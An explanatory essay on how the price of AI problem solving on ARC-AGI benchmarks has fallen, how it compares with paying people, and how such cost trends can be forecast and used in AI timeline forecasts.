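Token prices are the best available guide to the cost of these runs. Willison, who writes about software and AI, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. If it used as many tokens as its predecessor's best run, the test would cost about $15,100, or $274 per game. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results with fewer output tokens, so the actual cost may be lower.

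The cheapest strong performance probably came from the prize competition. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56% on the private games, more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the Standard harness. Tufa Labs' earlier entry ran on the contest's computers, which must cost far less than hundreds of dollars per game. But contest entrants can design their harness for these games, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models in either column.

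Harnesses built for the games have had even lower costs on the 25 that are public. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists these results from July 2026, and the harnesses' developers reported all of them.

| Date | System | Score | Whole test | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | NOOA | 85.1% | $332 | $13 |
| July 15 | baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 | $16 |
| July 19 | Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 | $26 |
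| July 29 | Tycho | 100% | $2,986 | $119 |

The price of the record score rose ninefold in under three weeks, and most of that increase came with the final tenth of a percentage point. But a 63.1% score had cost $4,788 in May, and by July 9 a customer could get a better score for a fourteenth of that price.

Several of these systems have the model write a program that imitates the game. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model proposes what the objects are and how each action changes them, writes those rules as code, and checks the code against what has happened so far. It then tests plans inside the program. A planned move that fails there doesn't count as an action in the real game, and running code is much cheaper than calling a large model.

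Zeng and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, then reran only those that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher score. This avoids paying for the stronger model where it isn't needed, but keeping the better of two scores also raises the average by luck. The games were public, so developers could improve their harnesses on the same games they reported. The $16 per game is therefore the price of running a tailored system on known games. Two months later, the verified price of a near-perfect score on unpublished games with a general harness was $342.

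### How long until a record becomes cheap?

The table shows the lag between each expensive record and a cheap equivalent, where cheap means at most one dollar per task. Cheap equivalents may have appeared earlier than the ones listed, so the lags are upper limits.

| Expensive result | Equivalent for under $1 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: 87.5% for $4,560, December 2024 | 98.0% for $0.52, February 2026 | 14 months |
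| ARC-AGI-2: 29.4% for $30.40, September 2025 | 33.6% for $0.23, around the end of 2025 | 3 months |
| ARC-AGI-2: 54.2% for $15.72, December 2025 | 61.4% for $0.04, July 2026 | 7.5 months |
| ARC-AGI-2: 84.6% for $13.62, February 2026 | 91.25% for roughly $0.20 to $0.40, December 2026 | 10 months |

The cheap result in the last row comes from the prize competition, whose exact budget for 2026 is uncertain. The real lag may be closer to six months, because Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's inexpensive line of models, also scored 84.6% in August. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, cost $0.23 per task.

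The lag was shorter on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, mainly because the first results were cheaper. A price of $4,560 has to halve about 12 times to reach a dollar, while prices between $14 and $30 only have to halve four or five times. Within ARC-AGI-2, the lag shows no sign of shrinking and seems to get longer at higher scores, which are harder for small models to reach, though three cases are too few to be sure.

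Three months after Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, no score near it has a verified price under a dollar per game. Judging by scores alone, cheaper models seem to be catching up fast. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a new high of 30.2% on July 24, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.0% 40 days later. Some of that speed may come from a change of harness, because ARC Prize began reporting Provider Adapter results between those dates. The contest winner also used different software around the model to score 72.56%, three months after Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a better harness can make a given score cheaper to reach, as a cheaper model can, and it doesn't require training a new model.

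## When is problem solving cheap enough for wide use?

One dollar per task is an arbitrary limit for calling a result cheap. A customer choosing between AI and a person would compare the AI's cost with the human price, the cost of paying a person to solve the same task. ARC Prize has published a human price for each version of the test, but the figures depend heavily on how it recruited and paid people.

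### What people cost

In his December 2024 report, Chollet put the human price of ARC-AGI-1 at roughly $5 per task and noted that ARC Prize had paid people to solve the puzzles. Crowd workers cost less in *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on the public tasks. It recruited over 1,700 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each person $10, plus $1 for solving a randomly selected task and explaining the solution adequately. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, the $10 covered five tasks, and the workers solved 64% of the public evaluation tasks on average. An attempt therefore cost about $2 and a solved task a little over $3.

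For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested people in person and arrived at $17 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that 407 participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The paper's counts roughly reproduce the $17. Participants solved 8,277 test grids in 515 sessions, or 16 per session. Some tasks have more than one test grid, so 16 grids make about 12 tasks:

$115 ÷ 12 + $5 ≈ $15

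$150 ÷ 12 + $5 ≈ $18

Much of this money went on getting people to attend. Only 70% of those who registered turned up, and ARC Prize set the fee with that in mind. It believes the real limit on human cost is $2 to $5 per task. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, which supports this estimate because that time costs about $3 at the rate of the $115 fee. At an ordinary wage of $20 an hour, it would cost 77 cents.

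On ARC-AGI-3, participants were again paid $115 per session and $5 per completed game. They attempted about nine games each, so ARC Prize puts the cost at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. A completed game costs more because some attempts fail. If six out of ten people finish a game, each completion costs about $26, including the bonus. For the hardest games that ARC Prize accepted, which only two of ten testers finished, each completion would cost about $69.

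ARC Prize also gives a far lower figure for the human cost, based on the energy the brain uses. It argues that most of the fee pays for a participant's time and willingness, and that brain energy is a closer match for what an AI system consumes. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents per game. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about half a million times as much as a person. Even DeepSeek's two-cent answers on ARC-AGI-1 cost about 600 times as much as the energy a person's brain uses in the 30 seconds they need.

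Counting only the cost of the electricity a brain would use could be a sensible way to compare brains and computers as physical machines, but only if the AI's cost were counted the same way. The retail price of a token also covers chips, buildings and staff. Wages are the right comparison for predicting deployment, because employers have to pay them to get a person's work.

### When did AI become cheaper than people?

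The table matches each human result with an AI system that scored about as well for less money. Other systems may have done so earlier, so each date is the latest at which AI could have first matched that result for less money.

| Human result | Human price | Cheaper AI system | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, average crowd worker: 64% | $2 to $5 | GPT-5.1, near the o3 preview's 75.7%, for about $0.67 | late 2025 |
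| ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's two original testers: 97% and 98% | $5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98.0% for $0.52 | February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, average participant: 53% to 60% | $17, or $2 to $5 | GPT-5.2, 52.9% for $1.90 | December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3, typical participant who finishes | $12.78 per attempt | none with a verified price | not yet |

In December 2024, Chollet predicted that AI problem solving would soon compete with human work on price, and on the grid puzzles it did within about a year. On ARC-AGI-3, people were still cheaper in September 2026. Astra's cheapest run cost $315 per game, which is about 25 times the human price per attempt and, if six in ten people finish, 12 times the human price per completed game.

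The date for ARC-AGI-2 is the least certain, because nobody knows exactly how well people do on it. ARC Prize lists an average of 60%. The blog post about the human baseline gives at most 53% for the semi-private tasks, because on average 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports that participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are averaged by task.

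These figures probably understate what a determined person can do. The study counted any task that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, and according to the blog post, participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they did best by skipping hard puzzles. If a fair human score is 75%, GPT-5.2 wasn't comparable to a person. The Decoder describes Poetiq's 75% on the public tasks, also from December 2025, as the first result above the human average, but at just under $8 it was cheaper than a person only by the $17 estimate. GPT-5.5 later scored about 85% for $1.87, which beat people on both score and cost.

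### The cost of an answer someone can rely on

A price per attempt leaves out failed attempts and the work of finding out which ones failed. Suppose an attempt costs a, checking its answer costs v, and the answer is right with probability p. If every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, the customer needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average and pays for a check each time:

cost of a checked solution = (a + v) ÷ p

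AI becomes worth using when a checked solution from it costs less than one from a person. In July 2026, OpenAI argued for a similar measure: the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors. OpenAI has an interest in this measure because it makes expensive models look better, but the arithmetic is sound.

The next table applies the formula to ARC-AGI-2 with v set at $0.50, the cost of 90 seconds of checking by someone who earns $20 an hour.

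| System | Price per attempt | Success rate | Cost of a checked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | $15.72 | 54.2% | $29.93 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | $1.90 | 52.9% | $4.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | $0.04 | 61.4% | $0.88 |
| The same model after a tenfold price cut | $0.004 | 61.4% | $0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, if it also costs $0.04 | $0.04 | 78.1% | $0.69 |

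GPT-5.2 Pro looked slightly cheaper than a person, who cost $17, but a checked solution from it cost about $30. A checked solution from a person would cost only about $18, because the $17 already appears to include people's failed attempts.

Between GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek's July model, the price per attempt fell 393-fold, but the cost of a checked solution fell only 34-fold. Another tenfold price cut would save just six cents per solution, and even a free model would leave the cost at 81 cents. Price cuts can reduce only the attempt price's share of the total, a ÷ (a + v), which was 97% for GPT-5.2 Pro and is 7% for the DeepSeek model. Raising the success rate now saves more than cutting the price. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek's October model at 78.1%. If it costs the same per attempt as the July model, the higher success rate cut the cost of a checked solution by 19 cents in under three months.

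Where software can check the answer, the checking cost v may be close to zero, so a cut in the solver's price lowers the total cost by nearly the same proportion. Programs with good automatic tests come close to this, as do ARC puzzles when the solver writes its rule as code and runs it on the demonstration pairs. Because building such checks costs money, *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that automation will reach the most profitable fields first, and describes many other possible uses as still too expensive or impractical.

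### Why trying again often fails

The formula assumes that failing one attempt doesn't change the probability of failing the next. In practice, a model that fails because it lacks the idea needed to solve a puzzle will probably fail the second attempt for the same reason.

ARC Prize's task-by-task results for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 show how strong this effect is. They record whether the model solved each public ARC-AGI-2 task at three levels of reasoning effort. On the first 30 tasks listed, it failed 12 at maximum effort, 12 at high and 19 at low. If the failures were independent, it should have failed about three tasks at all three levels:

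30 × (12 ÷ 30) × (12 ÷ 30) × (19 ÷ 30) ≈ 3

The model failed nine tasks at every effort level and solved 11 at every level, so two-thirds of the tasks were either easy for it or apparently out of reach. Repeated runs at the same effort level would presumably give even more similar results than these runs at different levels.

A sensible customer would therefore stop after one or two failures and pay a person. If the customer hands over a task after one failed attempt and the person then solves it, the average cost is

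a + v + (1 − p) × human price

With DeepSeek's July model and a human price of $17, the total comes to $7.10, of which $6.56 pays the person. If the model were free, the total would still be $7.06. GPT-6.2 solves 95.8% of the semi-private tasks. A model with that success rate could be priced at $5.80 per attempt, 145 times DeepSeek's price, and still cost the customer less overall. At a human price of $3, the DeepSeek total falls to $1.70, and customers would save less by choosing a better model, so its price premium would have to be smaller.

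Failures matter even more on long tasks. METR has found that AI agents are much cheaper than people when they succeed, but that comparison leaves out the money spent on failed runs. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 cost as much per hour as a human engineer by Ord's figures, but it completed only half of them. Each success therefore cost about $480, excluding the cost of checking it, compared with $240 for the engineer.

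If the chance of success is one half at METR's time horizon and halves with each additional horizon of task length, a task five times as long as the horizon takes 32 attempts on average, and one ten times as long takes 1,024. A tenfold price cut buys ten times as many attempts, but lengthens the longest affordable task by only 3.3 horizons. Ord thinks a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, in which success declines more slowly, is probably right. On Hamilton's curve, the same two tasks would take about 6 and 16 attempts. The AI's attempts then become affordable, but for the longer task a person may have to review 16 long pieces of work to find the good one.

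### Costs outside the formula

A business also has to connect the model to its data, change its procedures and train its staff. These are one-time costs, so they are a greater burden for small users. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines this for computer vision, the automatic interpretation of images. It describes a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. That work costs about $14,000 a year, much less than a custom system to replace it. Across the American economy, the paper found that only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks go to work that would be cost-effective to automate.

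That estimate predates cheap general-purpose models that accept images. The bakery no longer needs to train a vision system, and each check may cost almost nothing. But someone still has to install a camera, decide what counts as spoiled and deal with mistakes. Svanberg and colleagues expected automation to spread faster if suppliers sold AI as a service to many firms, which is how most companies now buy it.

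Unchecked mistakes add to the cost. If a wrong answer does $500 of damage and the model is right 99% of the time, the expected damage is $5 per answer, or 125 times the DeepSeek model's price on ARC-AGI-2. Even when a model does the work well, a company may keep paying a professional to approve it, because the professional or an insurer then bears part of the risk.

The price of an answer also depends on how quickly the customer needs it. The o3 preview took 1.3 minutes per puzzle in its smaller run and 13.8 minutes in its larger one, while people need about 30 seconds. OpenAI charges twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol answers that arrive up to 2.5 times as fast. A customer that needs immediate answers, such as a call center, therefore pays more than the leaderboard price, while one that can wait until the next day may pay less.

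A low price also doesn't guarantee that customers can buy as much as they want. Providers impose rate limits to share out scarce computing capacity, and these limits contributed to the failed requests in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. OpenAI says it has to plan infrastructure years ahead, while demand changes much faster.

Falling prices increase demand. If a task takes a tenth of the computation but people use the model for twenty times as many tasks, total computation doubles. Prices might then stop falling, or providers might ration access, even though each answer takes less computation to produce. So the price a few early users pay may not hold when many more people want the same service.

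### What paid work shows

Scores on professional tasks have also risen quickly. GDPval tests models on well-specified knowledge work from 44 occupations, with graders comparing each model's work to that of industry professionals. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that the model won or tied on 70.9% of tasks, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.

Even a model that costs 1% as much as a professional wouldn't cut the bill by 99%. Suppose the professional charges $400 for a task, the model costs $4, and reviewing its work takes a quarter of the professional's time. The customer tries the model once and has the professional redo the work if it isn't good enough:

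$4 + $100 + 0.291 × $400 ≈ $220

The saving is 45%, and a tenfold price cut would add less than one percentage point to it. This estimate counts every loss on GDPval as unusable work, which is too harsh, since a slightly worse report may only need editing. On the other hand, real assignments are often less clearly specified than test tasks, which could reduce the saving.

High scores on unfamiliar puzzles don't guarantee reliable work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, but TecStudio later relayed complaints from users that it interrupted long tasks with odd questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret and repeated steps in loops. It also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. User complaints are a poor measure of how often these problems occur, but each one takes up a person's time and so raises v.

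People find many uses for the models anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI reported more than a billion active users and over two million businesses. Six months after signing up, people sent about 50% more messages a day and used ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. Part of this increase may be because people who found it useless had stopped using it. The increase also doesn't show much about token prices, because ordinary ChatGPT users pay a flat monthly fee or nothing.

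Price is presumably no obstacle for OpenAI's own staff. Codex, the company's tool for delegating work to AI agents, accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens they use each week. This suggests that when tokens are cheap, people use them mostly for long jobs rather than short questions, though a single agent can use as many tokens as thousands of chats. OpenAI also has lower integration costs than almost any other business because it is a software company with plenty of AI expertise.

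### When the cheap model is open

DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, so no single company controls who uses it. Faisal reports that the winning systems in the 2026 ARC Prize contests are open source and run offline, and ARC Prize removes prize candidates who refuse to publish their solutions. Open release gives researchers, small companies and people in countries that a provider doesn't serve access to abilities that only a few laboratories had shortly before. It also makes misuse harder to prevent. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can't do this once people have copies, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The puzzle solvers pose little danger because they can't do much else, but a general model that solves unfamiliar problems for cents could help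 with harmful projects as well as useful ones. The need to check such a model's work and liability for its mistakes may slow its spread among businesses, but they do less to deter someone who doesn't mind failed attempts or harm to others, so dangerous uses could become practical before most commercial ones.

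## How far ahead can a price curve be projected?

In September 2026 the cheapest near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $315 per game, about 25 times what ARC Prize paid a person per attempt. How soon AI becomes cheaper than people at these games depends on how fast that price falls. Researchers have long used two simple models to forecast the cost of other technologies, and they have measured how far off those forecasts usually are.

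### Two models of falling cost

Moore's law began as a prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−rt)

Here r is the rate of decline, and the halving time is 0.693 ÷ r. Anyone who extends a halving time into the future is using this model.

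Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, depends on output instead of the calendar. Cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever the total number of units ever made doubles:

cost = constant × (cumulative output)^(−w)

For space launches, *From Sputnik to Starship* puts w at about 0.34, which means the cost per kilogram fell 21% with each doubling of the total payload sent to space.

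Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law only to data from before a chosen past date, then compared its forecasts with the later data. Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

The results were so similar because output usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, then w = r ÷ g and the two laws give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only when growth in output speeds up or slows down, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

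Wright's law predicts prices from cumulative output, but we can't fit it to ARC-AGI prices because nobody publishes how many unfamiliar problems AI systems have solved in total. Ordinary learning from production couldn't explain the fall in price anyway. With the exponent for space launches, the 392-fold fall during 2025 would have required cumulative output to grow about 42-million-fold in a year. That leaves Moore's law, which predicts prices from the date alone and ignores effort, so its forecast won't change if companies cut their spending on AI.

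### Why a few points give a wide range

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a random walk with drift:

log of this year's price = log of last year's price + drift + random shock

In a random walk with drift, the drift is the average yearly change, and each shock has a lasting effect. The next forecast therefore starts from the latest price, however surprising it was. Forecasting with a trend line fitted by regression instead means assuming that shocks are temporary and that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

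The estimated drift is the average past change in the log price. When these changes are added up, the prices in between cancel out, so the drift depends only on the first and last prices. An unusual price at either end can therefore distort the whole forecast.

The expected size of the error is

(typical error ÷ K)² = (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

where K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, m is the number of past changes and τ is the number of years ahead. The first τ reflects future shocks, which add up even if we know the drift exactly. The τ² ÷ m term comes from error in the drift, which grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K from the same few changes. The formula works only when m is greater than 3.

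Transistor prices, for example, fell by about 39% a year, with a K of 0.24 in natural logarithms. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically be off.

| Past yearly changes | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no finite answer | no finite answer |
| 4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

ARC-AGI prices have a much shorter history and far larger shocks. The lowest verified prices per task for an 87.5% score on ARC-AGI-1, taken every six months from December 2024 to December 2026, are $4,560, $4,560, $11.64, $0.52 and $0.02, if no cheaper system has appeared since July. These prices give only four changes, with a K of 2.44 per half-year. The forecast for December 2027 is then $0.00004 per task, with a typical error of a factor of 1,500 in either direction, so a price of $0.06, which is higher than today's, would be only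 one typical error above the forecast.

Monthly prices would provide more changes but hardly any more information, because in most months no cheaper system appears and the change is zero.

### A test on past prices

By mid-December 2025, the price of an 87.5% score had fallen from $4,560 to $11.64 in 356 days, halving every 41 days. A forecaster who extended that trend 232 days to July 31, 2026 would expect another 5.6 halvings and predict a price of about $0.24. A more cautious forecaster, who expected the tenfold yearly fall typical of other AI tests, would predict about $2.70.

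ARC Prize measured $0.02 for DeepSeek's model. The first forecast was 12 times too high and the second 135 times.

Extending the 2025 trend into 2026 gave a wrong forecast because the causes of the fall in cost were changing. A forecaster who knew that reducing the number of attempts could save little more would probably have expected the fall to slow, but the switch to a small model sped it up. The tenfold forecast was wrong because it describes an average across many models, not the gap between a near-record result and the cheapest system.

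It would be tempting to conclude that prices fall faster than expected and to draw a steeper line. There are several reasons not to.

Whether the forecast was too high or too low depends on the date used for comparison. On July 30, the lowest verified price was $0.52, so the $0.24 forecast would have been too low by about half.

The projection also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 84%, the price fell from $4,560 to $0.17 during 2025. Continuing that trend to the end of July gives a price of less than a tenth of a cent, but the actual price was between half a cent and two cents. This forecast was far too low, while one made with the same method and nearly the same dates, but a threshold three and a half points higher, was far too high.

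A 12-fold miss isn't surprising. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and fitted two curves to this relationship. Extended to the 2025 rate of decline, the curves give typical errors of 4-fold and 41-fold over 232 days, not counting any error in the drift. Both figures are rough because they extrapolate well beyond the data, where the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, became only about 2.3 times cheaper per year.

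Finally, extending the steeper line soon gives absurd results. If the price kept falling as it did between December 2025 and July 2026, it would drop about 25,000-fold in a year, to $0.0000008 per task. At DeepSeek's current rates, that buys about three tokens, too few to write out even a small grid.

### Where the ARC-AGI data break the model

The halving times on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which range from 25 to 91 days, all end with the same DeepSeek model, and several begin with the same run of the o3 preview. If DeepSeek had released its model three months later, all of them would have been longer. Because the halving times share these data points, tracking more thresholds adds fewer independent observations than it seems to.

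Unlike a random walk, which can move up or down, a fixed-score price can never rise, because it is the lowest price any system has achieved so far. If a company raises its prices or withdraws a model, the record remains. The lowest price can also fall just because ARC Prize tests more systems. Suppose the costs of systems that reach a certain score typically differ from the average by a factor of three. The cheapest of 50 such systems will cost about a third as much as the cheapest of five, even if the technology hasn't improved.

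Another problem is that the starting price may be too high, because the o3 preview's larger run was unusually wasteful. If 200 samples per task would have been enough instead of 1,024, the starting price would have been about $890, and the same method would have predicted $0.69 for July 2026 rather than $0.24.

Scores also have a ceiling. ARC Prize reports that five models from three companies each scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in October and November 2026. The puzzle or two that they all missed may be ambiguous or contain a mistake. There is no price to project for a score of 99%, and companies have little reason to spend more to reach it.

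The price also has a floor, because a language model has to read the puzzle and write the answer. If the puzzle takes 1,600 tokens to read and the answer takes 200 to write, one attempt without any reasoning would cost about 0.03 cents at DeepSeek's rates. The current price of two cents could fall about 70-fold before reaching that floor, or about 35-fold if the system makes two attempts. After that, it could fall only as fast as the price of tokens. Solvers that aren't language models can cost less, as Case and Danger's search program did, but so far only with much lower scores.

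The test itself also changes. Cost forecasts work best with a unit that stays the same, such as a kilowatt-hour. Farmer and Lafond mention television sets as a bad case because their quality improved so much. An ARC-AGI score is a fairly stable unit within one version of the test but not across versions. ARC Prize's *Blog* announced ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, and ARC-AGI-4 should follow in early 2027. Each version is thus developers' main target for about a year, so a five-year price forecast for any version would extend far beyond the period when anyone is trying hard to lower the cost of solving it.

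### A projection for ARC-AGI-3

Forecasting is still possible despite these problems, but it requires a wide range and a short horizon. The forecast here is for the lowest verified cost per game, by December 5, 2027, of scoring at least 95% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. Results from either of ARC Prize's two harnesses count. Systems built specifically for these games are excluded, so the forecast covers models that customers can also use for other work. The threshold is 95% so that the result doesn't depend on the last few points.

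The starting price is $315 per game, from GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort, which ARC Prize published in September 2026. Several newer models also score above 95%, but their costs aren't available. About 15 months separate the starting price from the target date, so the calculation is

price in December 2027 = $315 ÷ (yearly fall)^1.25

The uncertain part is how much the price falls each year. ARC-AGI-3 has almost no price history because the best score was still 30.2% in late July 2026, so the rates below come from other tests.

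| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Price per game in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | open-weight models on science questions | $47 |
| 40-fold | roughly the fall on ARC-AGI-1, without the saving from fewer attempts | $3 |
| 480-fold | ARC-AGI-2, score of 52% | $0.14 |

The projected price is between $0.14 and $47, with a middle estimate of $3. This projection leaves out the 2,100-fold yearly fall of the ARC-AGI-1 record, because Astra's run didn't draw a thousand samples per task. The better harness, which preserved Astra's reasoning, had also already removed some waste. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens in that harness on games it solved in both.

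We can again use Farmer and Lafond's two curves to estimate how likely the price is to land inside the range. With a yearly fall of 40-fold, the probability is about 95% or 64%, depending on the curve. These figures ignore uncertainty about the drift, but a probability of around 80% seems reasonable.

The floor makes a price far below the range unlikely. Suppose a game takes 200 actions and the model reads about 4,000 tokens after each one. At DeepSeek's rates, reading alone would cost about 11 cents per game, close to the bottom of the range. A much lower price would require cheaper tokens or a model that writes a program to play most of the game.

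Cheap general models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3's games. ARC Prize reports that DeepSeek's October model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. But in July, developers using harnesses built for the public games reported 99.9% at $26 per game. A general model would need to cost only about a ninth as much per game to reach the middle estimate.

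The price has probably fallen already. Token prices fell 20% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports a 60% cut for cached input (text the provider has already processed). If GPT-6.2 Astra uses as many tokens as its predecessor, a game would cost between $126 and $252, depending on how much of the input was cached. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index at about 15% of the cost per task. If the same held on ARC-AGI-3, a game would cost about $47, and the top of the range would already be within reach.

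A verified result like that should change the forecast. In the random walk model, the forecaster starts again from the newest price and keeps the same range of rates. If that price were $47 in December 2026, the projected price a year later would be between $0.10 and $10, with a middle estimate of about $1.20.

With the original starting price, AI would match the human price of $12.78 per attempted game around March 2027 at the fastest rate, around July 2027 at the middle rate, and in late 2028 at the slowest. The exact month means little, but at all three rates the crossover would come within about two years.

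The price forecast becomes almost useless if it is extended from December 2027 to December 2028. The highest and lowest forecast prices differ by a factor of about 330 for 2027, but would differ by a factor of 35,000 for 2028. The lowest price for 2028 would be $0.0003 per game, far less than the cost of reading the screens at current rates.

The projection fails if the lowest qualifying price on December 5, 2027 is above $47 or below $0.14. A price above $47 would mean that the cost of playing unfamiliar games is falling more slowly than the cost of answering science questions did, despite the fast start. A price below $0.14 would mean that the steep falls on the grid puzzles weren't limited to those puzzles. If ARC Prize stops testing new models on ARC-AGI-3 before then, the last verified price may be out of date, and the forecast would remain untested.

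## How do AI timeline forecasts take cost into account?

Projecting the price of a task gives the date when AI will do it as cheaply as a person. Most timeline forecasts predict a different date, such as the year when AI can do all of a company's programming. How much cost matters in a forecast depends on which of three dates it predicts.

The first demonstration comes when a system first does the task, whatever the price. Price parity comes when a system does it for no more than it would cost to have a human do it. Wide use comes when a large share of the people who could benefit from such a system use one regularly.

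The first demonstration of an 87.5% score on ARC-AGI-1 was in December 2024. Price parity had come by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 beat that score for $1.88 per task, compared with about $5 for a person. There is no third date because there is no practical demand for solving colored-grid puzzles. Programming has all three dates, which can be years apart or nearly the same. If the first model that can do a job already costs less than a human worker, the first two dates are the same.

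### Affordable training

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, for the funder Open Philanthropy, put affordability at the center of the forecast. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates came from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Such a system becomes possible in the first year when

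computation needed × price of computation ≤ the most a developer would spend on training

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a system, and better chips reduce the price of that computation. Suppose the computation needed halves every three years, its price halves every two and a half years, and training budgets double every two years. The ratio of training cost to budget then halves about 1.23 times a year, so a system that costs a million times the current budget becomes affordable after about 16 years. Cotra's median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

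This forecast is about the first demonstration, because the cost in the formula is the cost of training. ARC-AGI prices measure the cost of running a model, so they are relevant to the forecast only indirectly, as evidence that algorithms are improving.

### The superhuman coder of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, relied on a forecast that includes running costs in the milestone it predicts. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder" for internal use. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 AI agents for every research engineer it has, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 1,000 engineers would have to run 30,000 such agents on that budget, so an equally skilled AI that was too expensive to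 run in those numbers wouldn't qualify.

One of their methods starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that test and real work. One gap, "cost and speed", is the step from matching human cost and speed to meeting the two 30-fold requirements.

| Forecaster | Median for the cost and speed gap | 80% interval |
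|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 months | 1 to 48 months |
| Jurkovic | 6 months | 1 to 36 months |
| FutureSearch (professional forecasters) | 13.5 months | 4.5 to 36 months |

For each forecaster, this is 16% to 18% of the sum of the medians for all seven gaps. The estimates in months are based on the 2024 pace of progress, so the gaps would close sooner if AI sped up research. The other method extends METR's time horizons and adds only four months for cost and speed, because AI agents were already much cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks.

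The estimates came mainly from past price declines. Lifland calculated that a 30-fold fall would take about 1.5 years if prices fell tenfold a year, and about four months if they fell 10,000-fold a year. Jurkovic also used ARC-AGI, where o3-mini matched an earlier performance at about a hundredth of the cost. Jurkovic doubted that the test measured relevant abilities, but thought the lower price might be a sign that developers were getting faster at distilling large models into small ones. ARC-AGI prices have already slightly influenced a prominent timeline forecast.

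In December 2025 Lifland reported a mistake in the cost and speed estimate, which should have considered speed and the number of copies instead. A worker who is 30 times as fast can do more than 30 ordinary workers, because they can't divide every job neatly among themselves. If the fast worker can do as much as 30² = 900 of them, the milestone requires 30 × 900 = 27,000 times as much labor. The corrected gap is about nine months using price trends from RE-Bench and 22 months using Epoch AI's. Although this is a large change to the gap, it has little effect on the whole forecast, since Lifland's 80% interval for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

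### When a company would rather keep the AI

The same group's later forecasts include cost in how they define a milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company would prefer this only if the AI was worth what it cost to run. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

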